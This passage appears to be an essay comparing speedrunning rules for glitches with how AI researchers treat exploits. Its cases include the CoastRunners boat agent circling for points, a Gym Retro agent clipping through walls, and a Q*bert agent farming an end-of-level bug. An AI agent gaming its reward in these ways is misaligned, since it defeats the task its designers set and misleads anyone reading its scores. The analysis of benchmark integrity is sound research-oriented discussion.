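Ricksand's own proposal is to allow a mechanic in a glitchless speedrun if and only if its use doesn't contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. He considers testing mechanics against the game's story instead, but rejects this because the story follows the path of an ideal player. In the story of *Ocarina of Time*, the hero doesn't cross a chasm by blowing himself up, but it is true in his world that explosions push people who stand too close.

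Damage boosts pass this test. So does visiting places in an unexpected order, since no law of nature in the game's world makes the hero follow the designers' route. Cheat codes usually fail, because nothing in most games' fiction makes the hero invincible. Some techniques are doubtful, such as a mid-air sword stroke that carries the hero further. Ricksand suggests that the sword's weight might explain it, though not very realistically. He also admits that his test would ban many techniques that glitchless communities now allow, but he accepts this because he thinks their current lists are arbitrary.

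The test seems to depend on knowing what the designers had in mind, which they don't always convey. Ricksand replies that players can ask what a hypothetical designer would have meant, judging only by the game itself. Glitches fail this test even if the real designers left them in on purpose, because they look out of place beside the rest of the game. The test can also be stated without mentioning designers, by asking what the game directs players to imagine. Judging by the game itself is practical for old games, whose designers are seldom available, although a designer of Q\*bert did comment on an agent's strange play.

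He concedes that the test gives no guidance for abstract games, which have no fictional world, but says that most games popular with speedrunners have one. Invincible Ink's blog post *The Grasshopper's Gotta Go Fast* takes a broader view, in which even games without an obvious story have a fiction, because whatever a game presents as important is part of it. This view helps only to a degree, because a few coloured blocks on an Atari screen may suggest a world in which walls are solid but give little indication of whether a bonus should arrive twice.

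### Two meanings of "intended"

In CoastRunners, boats can turn in circles, hit one another and travel the wrong way along the course. They can evidently catch fire and keep going. Targets that return after a boat knocks them over would be odd in real life, but the game presents them as part of its world, as *Ocarina of Time* does with magic. The agent's timing relied only on these returning targets. Every mechanic therefore passes Ricksand's test, and so does the loop, even though the boat never finishes the race.

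This isn't really a mistake in the test, because Ricksand designed it for speedruns, whose players have already agreed to reach the ending. It only has to judge how they get there. In a speedrun of CoastRunners, circling in the lagoon would be legal but wouldn't help the player finish. An agent that learns from the score doesn't have to finish. The story-based rule that Ricksand rejected would probably exclude the loop, since the story of a boat race involves somebody reaching the finish, but it would also exclude damage boosts.

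OpenAI later reported a contrasting case from Gym Retro, its collection of games for training agents. An agent discovered that it could slip through the walls of a level, which let it move right and score more. If the walls are solid in the game's world, this fails Ricksand's test. But players usually get through such a level by moving right, so the agent may well have come closer than the boat did to doing what its game was for.

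The two cases differ because "intended" can refer to how a mechanic should work or to what the game is for. A wall should stop a character, so the agent that slipped through one defeated an intended mechanic. CoastRunners is for racing, and the boat didn't race, although the game's mechanics worked normally. The speedrunners' definition of an exploit, an intended mechanic with an unintended result, doesn't separate these meanings. A damage boost and the lagoon loop both fit it, although only the boost brings the player closer to the end of the game.

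Speedrunners can also preserve most of a game's mechanics while discarding its purpose. Hemmingsen gives the example of Morrowind, a role-playing game with nearly 450 quests on an island that players are supposed to explore. When he wrote, the record in its "No Major Glitches" category was 4 minutes 56 seconds. He thinks such a run plainly subverts what the designers wanted.

It is often easier to find evidence of how a mechanic should work than of what a game's purpose is. If walls stop characters everywhere else in a game, a wall that doesn't is probably a mistake. The purpose of CoastRunners is less clear, because the course and rival boats suggest a race, while the score and returning targets suggest a hunt for points. Bernard Suits, whose theory of games the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, holds that every game has a goal that people can describe apart from its rules,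 such as crossing the line in a marathon. In CoastRunners, a player could reasonably name either the finish line or a high score. Most people would choose the finish line, but they would be relying on what they know about boat races in general.

OpenAI's judgment that the agent failed is sound whatever the game's makers wanted. Clark and Amodei had put CoastRunners in a benchmark of racing, and the score didn't measure racing. In a benchmark for collecting points, the same play would have been a good result. The judgment therefore depended on the researchers' own purpose, which outsiders learned from the same post that reported the failure.

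## The view that a declared set of rules decides

Conventionalists hold that players decide by agreement what counts as legitimate play. Ricksand gives the example of two basketball teams that agree to change a rule, after which they are playing a modified game and nobody who follows the new rule is cheating. Speedrunners do much the same with video games. They can write one set of rules for *Ocarina of Time* that allows a glitch and another that bans it, and keep separate records, without settling whether the glitch is really part of the game.

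SDA Knowledge Base's *What is a speedrun?*, an article from the speedrunning site Speed Demos Archive, treats a speedrun as an optimisation problem. In a game with two buttons, a player can press neither, either or both in each frame, so one second of play allows $4^{60}$ different sequences of inputs. The speedrunner wants the shortest sequence that reaches the ending. Let $P$ be all the sequences that reach it in the game as programmed, and $A$ the sequences that use only techniques the players have agreed to allow. If $T(x)$ is the time a sequence takes, then

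$$\min_{x \in P \cap A} T(x) \;\geq\; \min_{x \in P} T(x).$$

Extra rules only remove options, so the best possible time under them can't beat the best possible time without them. According to the article, a sequence with a glitch belongs to $P$ like any other, and banning it creates a new problem. A glitchless record may therefore be the better performance even if it is an hour slower.

Defining $A$ is the hard part. The article uses the example of Klotski, a sliding-block puzzle in which the player must get a red block out through an exit. If the programmer forgot to put a floor under one corner, dropping the red block through the hole is clearly a glitch. But a player can also save a move by pushing other blocks out of the exit first. No rule forbids this and the code is working correctly, although the programmer probably never thought of it. People could reasonably disagree about whether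 a "glitchless" solution may include it.

### The *Ocarina of Time* lists

*Ocarina of Time* players have been arguing about such cases for more than a decade. When the leaderboard site ZeldaSpeedRuns added a glitchless category, it adopted rules that Japanese players had already used for some time. Its announcement, *All Dungeons and Glitchless added to Ocarina of Time leaderboards*, calls a solid set of rules "incredibly difficult" to write.

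*Submission #8036* (SwordlessLink, 2023) reproduces a later version of the rules in its notes to a tool-assisted run. Players voted on these rules so that they could compare times. The rules include the principle "If the means are not a glitch, neither are the ends," which means a runner may skip any part of the game, however important, without using a banned technique. They then list 26 allowed techniques and 29 banned ones.

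One allowed entry is "Touching misplaced or accidentally-exposed loading zones". A loading zone is an invisible area that sends the player to the next place. Near the end of the game, a magical barrier blocks the way into a tower, but a runner can land on a piece of wall just below the barrier, touch the loading zone behind it and enter the tower. SwordlessLink calls this just an oversight by the developers.

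The rules ban "Abusing actors which have not had a chance to update after loading", where actors are the game's characters and objects. For example, in the first version of the game, a player can hurt the boss of the Shadow Temple by dropping a bomb from the room above. The boss appears so far below the player that the game doesn't start running the boss's code. The areas where the boss can take damage stay at the default coordinates 0,0,0, where the bomb hits them.

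Both tricks depend on something the developers presumably got wrong. They differ in that the tower trick uses ordinary movement in a badly built level, while the bomb trick uses a character in a broken state. But another group of players could easily have drawn the line elsewhere. The same lists allow "momentary" antigravity and ban "extended" antigravity, which looks more like a compromise than a discovery about the game.

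No list can name techniques that nobody has found yet, so the rules also need a default. An older ZeldaSpeedRuns list, with runs from 2013 to 2018, states that anything questionable and unlisted is probably banned. By contrast, *Submission #9546* (Eumeus14, 2025) reports that the rules for the game's sequel, *Majora's Mask*, are meant to name every banned technique, which implies that players may use the rest. The default might matter more than the list for a learning agent, which can find tricks that no human has tried.

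### The gate that split the category

The *Ocarina of Time* players eventually split their glitchless category in two, after a dispute that Kotaku reported. In Gerudo Fortress, a large gate blocks the way to the desert. A player called Rosewater found that a bomb blast could throw the hero off a high platform and a mid-air sword slash would then carry him over the gate, which saved four or five minutes. The trick looked possible only in a tool-assisted run until Daniel Baamonde, who held the glitchless record, did it by hand.

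The trick used no unintended mechanic, but it skipped so much that some runners thought it as drastic as a glitch. Makai, who was in second place, explained that Japanese players judged both the technique and its result, while Western players judged only the technique. The two camps also disagreed about what "out of bounds" meant. Some runners applied it to any place the developers never intended the hero to reach, and others only to the area beyond the edge of the map. Baamonde at first expected the argument to break up the community, but later thought two sets of rules could suit everyone.

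By 2023 the looser category was Glitchless Any%, with the rules described above. SwordlessLink's *Submission #8267* (2023) gives the rules for the stricter one, Glitchless All Main Quests. Runners must finish all eight main dungeons and other listed tasks, such as feeding the giant fish Jabu-Jabu before entering its belly. They can't go out of bounds or touch exposed loading zones, both of which the looser category allows. The stated aim is a speedrun that *feels* glitchless, so the rules more or less turn the view that the intended game decides into a checklist. In the first half of 2023 the unassisted records were 2 hours 12 minutes for Any% and 3 hours 36 minutes for All Main Quests.

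### New categories instead of bans

Speedrunners learned early that a separate category causes less trouble than a ban. Until 2005, Speed Demos Archive banned dying on purpose to save time. It also banned saving and reloading to move across the map unless a runner couldn't avoid it, and even then it added a penalty if the move saved time. SDA Knowledge Base's *Rule history* records that the site then allowed both in separate categories.

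Vice City's Script Stack Underflow glitch shows how this works with a much more powerful trick. It cut the game's any% record from 53 minutes to 12. Nick007J explains the glitch in *Info*, a guide for other runners. Each of the game's scripts keeps a stack of places to return to. When a script tries to return with an empty stack, the counter drops below zero and wraps round to 65,535, so the game fetches a value from far outside the stack. For certain scripts, that location happens to hold a variable that players can set. Nick007J attributes this to luck and to the way an old compiler arranged the game's memory.

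Runners set the variable by making a character disappear and reappear inside a window of about a quarter of a second. McGee (2025) reports in *Not All Exploits Are Bad* that only about 27 percent of the timings in that window work and that the others crash the game.

Runners dealt with this glitch without having to settle what a glitch is. They named it and opened a "no-SSU" category that excludes it. Hemmingsen stresses that they did not cancel the records of people who had used it, and that any% stayed active. He compares this to swimming, where the front crawl was faster than the breaststroke and took over freestyle races, and swimmers preserved the breaststroke by giving it separate events.

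Hemmingsen also thinks that "glitchless" is misleading. He knows of no category that excludes all glitches, or even most of them, and says the term means "selectively excluding certain glitches", usually to protect challenges that runners enjoy. The *Ocarina of Time* lists support this, as does a 2024 incident in Vice City's "No Major Glitches" category. GamesRadar+'s *GTA* (2024) reports that the speedrunner Joshimuz was nearly 100 minutes into a run when a policeman sped across the ground to his ice cream truck and arrested him. Obbe Vermeij, one of the game's original developers, explained that this was a bug. The policeman could find no way to the truck's door, so the game's "panic code" moved him there. The category's rules restrict which glitches the player may use, but they can't stop the game from producing others.

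The system depends on people labelling their results. Guinness World Records' *Fastest Any% completion of Grand Theft Auto* gives a Vice City time of 8 minutes 35 seconds from 2020 without mentioning the glitch, and a reader who doesn't know the categories might credit the time to extraordinary driving. When a former developer commented on an eight-minute run, GTA BOOM reported, fans replied that it belonged to "any% SSU", which is about as good an answer as possible to whether the run was legitimate.

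### TASVideos' standard goals

*Ocarina of Time* and *Vice City* have players who know them thoroughly. TASVideos, which publishes tool-assisted runs, has to judge submissions for thousands of games, including many that hardly anybody plays, so it keeps a short list of standard goals that apply to any game. It describes the main ones roughly as follows.

| Goal | What the run must do | Use of glitches |
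|---|---|---|
| Fastest completion (any%) | Reach the ending as fast as possible | Allowed |
| No major skips | Reach the ending without skipping large parts of the game | Allowed, except for unintended skips of gameplay that is otherwise unavoidable |
| Full completion | Complete all the content | Allowed, unless they directly fulfil the requirements |
| Score attack | Get the highest score, and otherwise finish fast | The same as for full completion |
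| Glitchless | Reach the ending as fast as possible | No known glitches, "defined per game in accordance with the community" |

Score attack is the goal closest to what an Atari agent does. Its rule on glitches seems to let a player slip through a wall to reach a bonus, but not corrupt the memory that holds the score. The site also bans endless scoring loops that delay the ending. For every goal, it bans tricks that work only because of an emulator bug.

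TASVideos added three of these goals recently: no major skips in October 2021, maximum score in July 2022 and glitchless in August 2023. The glitchless rule lets each game's players define the term, as the site already did in practice. When SwordlessLink submitted the *Ocarina of Time* run in February 2023, the judge consulted staff and players, found their definition clear enough and accepted the run.

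Since July 2022, TASVideos has accepted built-in cheat codes that add gameplay, as a separate branch. Speed Demos Archive's article gives an older example from *Bucky O'Hare*, where runners use a code to unlock a difficulty setting that people had thought impossible to beat. Cheat codes were a serious problem for the view that the program decides, but a conventionalist can give them their own category.

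### Are the rules arbitrary?

Ricksand mainly objects that conventionalism describes what players accept without giving a reason for it. He cites the philosopher Nicholas Dixon, who argues that a conventionalist can't criticise a widely accepted practice. If players replaced that practice with another, the conventionalist would have to endorse the new one too, and couldn't defend either one. The same run could then set a record or be invalid depending only on when somebody played it.

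The older *Ocarina of Time* rules, for example, allowed players to open underwater chests while wearing the Iron Boots. Both sets of rules from 2023 ban this, although neither the game nor its designers' intentions had changed.

One reply is that separate categories preserve both achievements. A runner who used Script Stack Underflow and a runner who avoided it each hold a valid time, and nobody needs to prove either set of rules wrong. This reply is convincing for large differences but less helpful for small ones, such as a treasure chest, because hardly anyone will start a new category over them.

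Players can also criticise rules using the reasons they gave for them. The rules of the looser glitchless category are supposed to depend only on techniques, not results, yet they ban "Dying to achieve anything other than a deathwarp", which allows or forbids dying depending on what the player gains from it. They also ban "Unloading an actor which clearly should be loaded", where "should" makes little sense without some idea of how the designers meant the game to work. A conventionalist can point out both problems and ask for another vote.

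A conventionalist can't use this kind of criticism against the aim itself. If players vote for a glitchless category that allows walking through walls, a conventionalist may find the name odd but has no grounds for calling the rule mistaken. That is probably fine in a hobby, but in research, people outside the group that agreed on the rule read a score as evidence of something, such as how well an algorithm explores or drives. If every laboratory agreed that circling in the CoastRunners lagoon counted as winning, their scores would be comparable but would not measure how well an algorithm races. Besides agreeing on a rule, researchers have to show that it fits what they want to measure.

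### How far the parallel with AI research goes

AI researchers already have something like speedrunning categories. Scores from the v5 Atari games, which use sticky actions, are not comparable with scores from the v4 games, and thirty-minute scores are not comparable with five-minute ones. The parallel is close for these settings because researchers choose them before the agent plays, anyone can use the same ones, and changing them creates a different contest without making the old results worthless.

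A ban on glitches is harder to apply to an AI agent than to a speedrunner, who can read the rules for a category and follow them. The agent is trained only to increase its reward, and its search can include anything the software permits, even if the researchers' paper bans it. To enforce the ban, the researchers would have to withhold the reward or end the episode whenever the glitch occurred, so they would need to know about the glitch in advance and write a program that recognises it. That program would need a more precise test than "clearly should be loaded", which a human moderator can interpret.

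Researchers therefore usually sort results after the fact, as speedrunners sometimes do. The moderators of *Metroid Dread* reviewed all the runs that used a technique called Pre-Skew and then moved them to a separate leaderboard, according to *Metroid Dread Leaderboard Governance Omnibus (2023-1)* (2023). So a rule can be useful even if it was written after the scores were known. But the moderators voted on their rule and applied it to every player's runs. A research group that decides whether its own agent's best score counts is judging a result it stands to gain from.

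A speedrunner whose run is moved to another leaderboard can play again without the trick, but an agent that finds a glitch that raises its score early in training may spend the rest of training perfecting it. If researchers then discard the glitched episodes, as they did with some scores in Montezuma's Revenge, the remaining ones don't show how well the agent would have played if the glitch had never raised its score. The true equivalent of two speedrunning categories would be two agents, one trained with the glitch available and one without it. Reporting a single agent's scores with and without the glitched episodes would take much less computation and still be more informative than one number.

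Speedrunners also know their games far better than most researchers can. 610 players have submitted 4,314 runs of Vice City to Speedrun.com, where Nick007J published the guide. While making the glitchless *Ocarina of Time* run, SwordlessLink asked the holder of the unassisted record why certain tricks did or didn't count as glitches, and offered to answer viewers' questions about anything that looked suspicious. Researchers often test an agent on dozens of games at once, and the agent can't explain what it did. Before they can apply any rule to a strange score, they have to work out how the agent got it.

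## Emulator fault or game fault? Q*bert and checks on the original console

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and changes each cube's colour by landing on it, while being chased by enemies, chiefly a snake called Coily. When every cube has the right colour, the game awards a bonus and starts the next level. In February 2018, three researchers at the University of Freiburg reported that an agent had finished the first level of the Atari 2600 version and then kept scoring on the finished pyramid. They didn't know why. Over the next two years, players on hobby forums worked out most of the explanation.

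### Close to a million points

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, tested whether a very simple evolution strategy from the 1970s could match a more specialised one that OpenAI had used on Atari games. Their agent was a neural network with about 1.7 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. In each generation, the software tried 798 randomly changed copies for one episode each and built the next network from the 50 highest scorers:

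$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \sigma \sum_{i=1}^{50} w_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the parameters before the update, $\epsilon_i$ is the random changes in the $i$-th ranked copy, and $\sigma$ is the size of those changes. The weights $w_i$ fall from about 8 percent for the best copy to almost nothing for the fiftieth. They depend only on a copy's rank, so a copy that wins by a million points has no more influence than one that wins by ten.

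The researchers trained three agents this way on Q\*bert, each for ten hours on 400 processors. They stopped each episode after 25,000 decisions, or about 28 minutes of play. One agent completed the first level and then jumped from cube to cube, seemingly at random. The game didn't advance to the second level. The platforms started to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues wrote that this happened "for a reason unknown to us". They called it an in-game bug, although their experiment didn't rule out an emulator fault.

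The trick usually failed. The researchers tested the finished agent in 30 episodes, each beginning with a random wait of up to 30 actions, and 22 ended with a low score. The mean was 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. Eight episodes of about 970,000 points and 22 averaging about 6,500 would produce roughly these figures. So this agent probably did worse in most episodes than the best agent trained with OpenAI's method, which scored 12,775 every time. Chrabaszcz and colleagues still marked their own agent as better because its mean was higher.

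The failures suggest that the trick depends on timing. Several Q\*bert agents in the study, including OpenAI's, got an identical score in all 30 episodes, so the random wait evidently didn't change their play, though it greatly affected the blinking platforms.

### Warren Davis and the two versions of the game

The footage soon reached Warren Davis, who designed and programmed the original arcade game. BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* quotes him as saying, "This certainly doesn't look right". He doubted that the arcade version would behave the same way, but added that he wasn't familiar with the Atari version's code. Knight's *AI trained to play old Atari games uncovers puzzling Q\*bert bug* also reports that Davis felt he couldn't say much about any port.

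The Atari 2600 Q\*bert was a port, a version of a game for another machine. The console was far weaker than an arcade cabinet, so the port was a separate program by a different programmer. Pixelated Arcade's *Q\*bert* lists that programmer as Dave Hampton. According to Psionic (2023), a member of the Atari forum AtariAge, Hampton discussed this work in a 2019 Computer History Museum interview.

Davis's comment is decent evidence that the design Hampton had to copy didn't include a blinking, endless level. But Davis wrote neither Hampton's program nor the emulator, so his comment couldn't show which of them had produced one. Hampton would have known more about what the Atari program was meant to do, but he might not have known how it actually behaved.

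Some of the news coverage obscured the question. The agent had played the Atari 2600 program in an emulator, but the BBC wrote that the researchers had used an updated version of the game, and Knight wrote that the agent had trained on a PC port. One reader commenting on Slashdot's *AI Cheats at Old Atari Games By Finding Unknown Bugs* (2018) insisted that the bug existed only in a "bad port", and another blamed the emulation. A bug in the Atari port would have been on the cartridges that people bought in the 1980s, while a bug in the emulator would not.

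### What players remembered and what one reproduced

AtariAge members were divided too. In a thread started by LS650 (2018), one member thought faulty emulation was more likely than an agent triggering something nobody had ever seen. The same member had seen BattleZone continue after the last life, with an invulnerable tank, on a modern imitation of an old console. In another thread, started by mckafka99 (2018), a player tried to move after completing a level and couldn't. Someone else pointed out that ALE used an old version of the Stella emulator, probably from the 3.x series.

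These suspicions were reasonable, but the evidence for them was weak. In decades of ordinary play, people could easily miss a trick that needs particular timing, since even the agent that had learned it failed in most of its test episodes. None of ALE's 18 actions combines opposite directions, which rules out a suggestion by one member of the second thread that the agent had pushed the joystick in two opposite directions at once.

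Two players remembered seeing the glitch on real machines. One had seen it once and didn't know how it started. The other, FujiSkunk, had seen it repeatedly and described it in mckafka99's thread. It happened when FujiSkunk was pulling on the joystick before the game had finished adding up the end-of-level bonus, always with Coily on the pyramid. Q\*bert would sometimes hop off the bottom and die, and the next level would begin in a completely different colour. FujiSkunk never noticed any extra points.

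In a post on 2 March 2018, nearly four weeks before anyone reported a reproduction, FujiSkunk correctly named the moment at which the player has to move. That detail makes the childhood memory harder to doubt, even though it surfaced just after a video of the same event.

On 28 March another member, gsampson35, announced in the same thread that the glitch had been found, and a few days later explained how to do it. The method is to follow the agent's route through the first level, pause for a split second when the level ends, and then move. Q*bert can move only on the bottom two rows. The player had filmed the process on an Atari console and put the video on YouTube.

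Atari Compendium's *Q\*BERT*, a list of the game's bugs and oddities, credits Glen Sampson and Scott Stilphen alongside the Freiburg researchers. It reports that if players repeat the agent's moves exactly, on a real cartridge or in Stella, a red Coily appears and the round ends normally. To trigger the bug, they have to pause slightly before the first jump. They can then climb higher by jumping while the cube under them is blue, or return to the normal game by jumping onto the remaining disc at the lower left. If they reach the top, a black Coily and garbled graphics appear and the round resets.

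In the final version of their paper, published in July 2018, Chrabaszcz and colleagues described the bug as previously unknown and added that it had since been reproduced on the original console. That is strong evidence of a fault in the game program, because it is hard to see how an emulator fault could cause the same behaviour on a console. But the player reproduced only the behaviour, not the agent's whole game, and nobody appears to have replayed the agent's inputs on a console frame by frame. The pause might mean that the timing of ALE's old emulator differed slightly from the console's, or just that people can't copy such precise inputs by hand.

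### A possible cause in the game's memory

The console video did not show the cause. In July 2020 ChildOfCv, another AtariAge member, proposed an explanation in LS650's thread, based on where the program stores its data.

The game stores the countdown for the end-of-level bonus in a single byte of memory, at address D0 in hexadecimal notation. Immediately before this byte is a list of horizontal positions, which the program uses to draw objects as they bounce down the pyramid. The list leaves out the top row because falling objects always land on the second row first. If the list has one byte for each remaining row, then row $r$ has the address

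$$\text{CB} + (r - 2).$$

The bottom row, row 6, is therefore at CF. The next address, D0, would belong to a seventh row, but the pyramid has only six.

A known bug in Coily's movement could put him in that row. The program moves Coily with a counter that runs down from 14 to zero. When it reaches 7, the program picks Coily's next square by shifting his target row and column by one toward Q\*bert. At zero, it moves him there. When a level ends, the program sets the counter to 32, and any value above 14 holds Coily still. Catching a green ball, which freezes the enemies for a while, has a similar effect.

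If the program raises the counter after it has passed 7 but before it reaches zero, the counter runs down past 7 again. The program then moves Coily's target a second time, and Coily jumps two squares instead of one. Players occasionally see this after a green ball.

The agent's route completes the level with Q\*bert on the bottom row and Coily just above him. Coily then moves down two steps instead of one, which puts him in row 7 rather than row 6. The program writes his horizontal position into the seventh row's place in the list, which actually holds the bonus countdown. Because the program keeps overwriting the countdown, it never reaches zero, so the level can't end and the game presumably keeps awarding the bonus.

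The hypothesis would explain several other observations. Coily disappears because row 7 is off the screen, and he stays off it because the program has no vertical position for that row and can't steer him back. Players still hear him because the program plays his sound when it picks a square, not when he moves. The hypothesis would also explain why FujiSkunk always saw Coily on the pyramid and why the agent's trick failed so often, since the level has to end in the short time between 7 and zero.

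ChildOfCv called this just a theory, and had not reproduced the glitch on a system that displays the contents of memory. Nobody appears to have published a confirmation since. The theory shouldn't be hard to test, because players can trigger the glitch in Stella. A tester would watch address D0 while the platforms blink and check that Coily's position keeps overwriting the countdown. If the theory is right, the level should end soon after the tester blocks those writes. The theory would still need to explain the black Coily and the garbled graphics at the top of the pyramid.

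### Replaying the inputs

The Q\*bert players worked by hand, but makers of tool-assisted speedruns can play their input files in another emulator or on the original machine. TASVideos uses the term "console verification" for playing them on the original machine. A small electronic device replaces the controller and sends the recorded inputs to the console. At least one such device, the PICTAS from late 2020, works with the Atari 2600.

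These replays often drift out of step with the game, and the character then walks into walls or dies. One reason is that emulators usually save one input per frame, but some games read the controller several times in a frame. Others may not read it when the console fails to finish a picture in time and shows the old one for an extra frame. If the device supplies its next input at each reading, one reading more or less than in the emulator shifts every later input. TASVideos therefore uses scripts that record when the emulated game reads the controller.

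Small timing errors in the emulator have the same effect. The emulator programmer Alyosha, who started the forum discussion *Impossible TASes*, describes an Atari 2600 run of River Raid that lasts more than an hour. The emulator's timer error added up to only several seconds over the whole run, but in a corrected version the recorded inputs barely get past the first bridge. Alyosha also found that a run of another Atari 2600 game failed on its first level after programmers fixed a timing bug.

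A failed replay is therefore poor evidence that a trick is impossible. In Mega Man, a game for the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), speedrunners used a glitch that depends on a regular interruption of the game's program. The interruption has to arrive after the program switches to a different part of the cartridge and before it records the switch. It did so in the emulator FCEUX, but in BizHawk, a more accurate emulator, it came two instructions too early and the glitch failed. The glitch also failed on a console. Alyosha then found another way to set it up, which worked in both BizHawk and a third emulator, Mesen. The glitch therefore appears to be possible on the console, though not with the original inputs.

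A TASVideos administrator makes the same distinction. The site bans emulator-only tricks, but the ban doesn't cover a trick that works on a console in principle and differs only slightly in timing or outcome. The Q\*bert glitch is acceptable by this standard, even though the agent's exact moves apparently don't work on a cartridge without the added pause.

A successful replay is much stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive. Battletoads generates random numbers whenever the NES is idle, so the same inputs can give different results. According to the same administrator, one recording seemed to work on a console after some adjustments, but the match was a coincidence. Players have also reported finishing Battletoads by pressing the reset button, which others attributed to a malfunctioning cartridge. A strange result seen only once, on one old machine, might come from a worn part. That risk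 is smaller for Q\*bert because several people describe the same behaviour.

### Starting memory and copies of the game

A console's memory may contain almost anything at power-on. Some games read parts of it before writing to them, so what the player does next can depend on leftover values. Forum members in TASVideos' *Console Verification R & D* call this the hardest problem in replaying a run. One of them wrote a program that fills the console's memory with known values before the game starts. The problem also affects NES games, and TASVideos' *Console De-Verified* describes it as not especially rare there.

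Emulators usually avoid the problem by filling the memory with zeros, which TASVideos calls standard practice. This makes runs repeatable, but a trick might then work only from a state that a real console seldom or never has. The site lets people choose other starting values in some emulators, but only if they can prove those values are possible on a console. A random wait at the start of an episode, like the one in the Freiburg experiment, changes when the agent starts to play, but every episode may still begin from the same memory.

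The copy of the game can also be at fault. Collectors label ROM files by quality, and TASVideos asks for files labeled "[!]", which marks a perfect copy. It bans files labeled as bad copies, hacked versions or versions with built-in cheats, because they may contain glitches that the real game doesn't have. It also encourages people to supply a checksum, a short number computed from the whole file, so others can confirm they have the same file. A research paper could easily include one too. If an agent found a trick that relied on a damaged file, the trick would work in every good emulator but fail on every genuine cartridge, and the researchers might blame the emulator.

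A trick that depends on a few frames could also appear or disappear when a game runs at another region's speed. European consoles ran at 50 frames a second and American ones at 60, and TASVideos doesn't normally let people run a European game at the American speed.

### Reading the program

Replays show whether a console behaves like an emulator, but finding the cause requires reading the game's code. Programmers do this by disassembling the ROM (translating its bytes back into instructions), which can be quick for small games.

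DanBoris (2020) investigated a bug in Asteroids for Atari's 8-bit home computers. If the player pauses the game, waits for the title sequence and then presses the space bar, the game resumes, but the player can't steer and nothing collides. DanBoris reproduced the bug and then disassembled the ROM. The title page and the game share a main loop, and the program uses one byte of memory to cycle the title page's colours. If that byte isn't zero, the loop treats the game in progress as the title page. ChildOfCv offered this kind of explanation for Q\*bert, but without having reproduced the bug.

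Reading a game's code may not settle whether its programmers made a mistake. *Entombed*, a study of a 1982 Atari 2600 maze game, reverse-engineered how the game generates its mazes and found what it calls an apparent 35-year-old bug. The researchers could work out exactly what the instructions did, but a disassembled program contains no comments explaining what its programmer intended.

### The Seaquest record that was impossible

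An emulator fault can go unnoticed for a long time even among specialists, as happened with Seaquest, another Atari 2600 game. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers. *Submission #4310* (morningpee, 2014) reached the maximum score of 999,999 in 1 minute 39.80 seconds by using what players called the No-Despawn glitch.

Normally, when the player's submarine hits an enemy, the enemy disappears at once and the player's submarine disappears 35 frames later. TASVideos explains that a special collision kept the enemy in place, which stopped the countdown on the player's submarine. The two could then keep colliding, and the score kept rising. This closely resembles the proposed explanation of the Q\*bert glitch, in which the player also keeps scoring because a countdown can't finish. Nobody could have told from the two videos that one bug was in a game and the other in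 an emulator.

The player who discovered the glitch had also been using an emulator, probably an early version of BizHawk. In *Seaquest*, Alyosha describes repeatedly failing to reproduce it in a newer version and becoming more convinced that the game had no such bug. Lobsterzelda later confirmed this in *Submission #7064*. On a real Atari 2600, or in a modern version of BizHawk, the player's submarine is destroyed before it gets far enough into the enemy to trigger the glitch.

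The 2014 run should therefore never have qualified for TASVideos. But the site doesn't remove published runs, and this one stayed up as the current record for years. Under the site's rules, however, a slower run without a known emulator bug replaces a faster run that has one. Lobsterzelda made such a run, lasting 17 minutes 1.97 seconds, and TASVideos (2021) published it that April, although it was more than 15 minutes slower than the run it replaced.

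TASVideos doesn't require console verification, though the Seaquest case might seem a good reason to. An administrator explained in the site's forum that he knew of no judge with a replay device, so the judges would have no way to tell whether a video of a console was fake. Anyone can replay an input file in an emulator, so the site relies instead on accurate emulators and on people who keep testing old runs after publication. AI researchers could copy this fairly easily by publishing an agent's inputs along with its score, the exact ROM and the emulator version. Chrabaszcz and colleagues released their code and videos, which gave players enough to work from.

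### Whether the points should count

The evidence indicates that the Q\*bert fault is in the game on the cartridge, though its exact cause is unconfirmed. Researchers can therefore fairly compare the agent's score with human scores from a console, if the human players knew about the glitch and could use it. No such comparison was possible for the 2014 Seaquest record.

The location of the fault doesn't settle whether the points should count. People who treat whatever the program allows as the rules will accept them, but those who judge by the intended game probably won't, because Hampton can hardly have wanted a level to continue after the player had completed it. Under declared rules, the answer depends on the category, and the details of the bug can matter. If ChildOfCv is right, the agent's points came directly from a corrupted countdown, which would probably break TASVideos' rule against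 corrupting memory to gain points in a score attack.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues had no rule against glitches. They kept the score in their results and described the bug openly, which seems fair in a study of how well a method searches for points. The weak part is the mean of 263,242, which is far from the agent's score in a typical episode. They could have avoided this by reporting the high-scoring and low-scoring episodes separately. In 24 comparisons with OpenAI's method, they counted nine significant wins, seven losses and eight ties. Without the agent that found the blinking platforms, they would have had eight wins and seven losses, which would still support their main conclusion that the two methods perform about equally well.

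## How researchers treated glitched scores in Montezuma's Revenge

Chrabaszcz and colleagues dealt with one strange Q\*bert score, but researchers who trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari 2600 game, ran into about half a dozen anomalies between 2018 and 2026. They kept some of the resulting scores, threw others out, and in two cases changed the software or the rules of the test. Their decisions are easy to compare because they all involve the same game.

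### Rooms, keys and the treasure room

Parker Brothers published the game in 1984, and Atarimania's *Montezuma's Revenge* lists Henry Will IV as its programmer. The player guides an explorer called Panama Joe through a labyrinth of ladders, ropes and skulls. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, describe the first level as a triangle of 24 rooms with locked doors and four keys. Joe has to collect three keys and save two for a room near the end, which by their count requires visiting at least 15 rooms.

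The last room of each level holds the treasure. According to AtariProtos, a site about Atari games, the player's character, Joe, has only a few seconds to grab jewels before he falls through the floor into the next level. Each jewel is worth 1,000 points. From the third level on, the levels are almost identical, so a good player can keep playing more or less indefinitely.

Before the treasure room, rewards are rare. To get the first key, Joe has to climb down a ladder, cross to a rope, climb down another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, report that random inputs earn a reward only about once in half a million steps. Researchers therefore use the game mainly to test exploration, which is how well an algorithm finds rewards many correct moves away. They value a high score because it suggests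 the agent got a long way through the labyrinth.

### The key that came back

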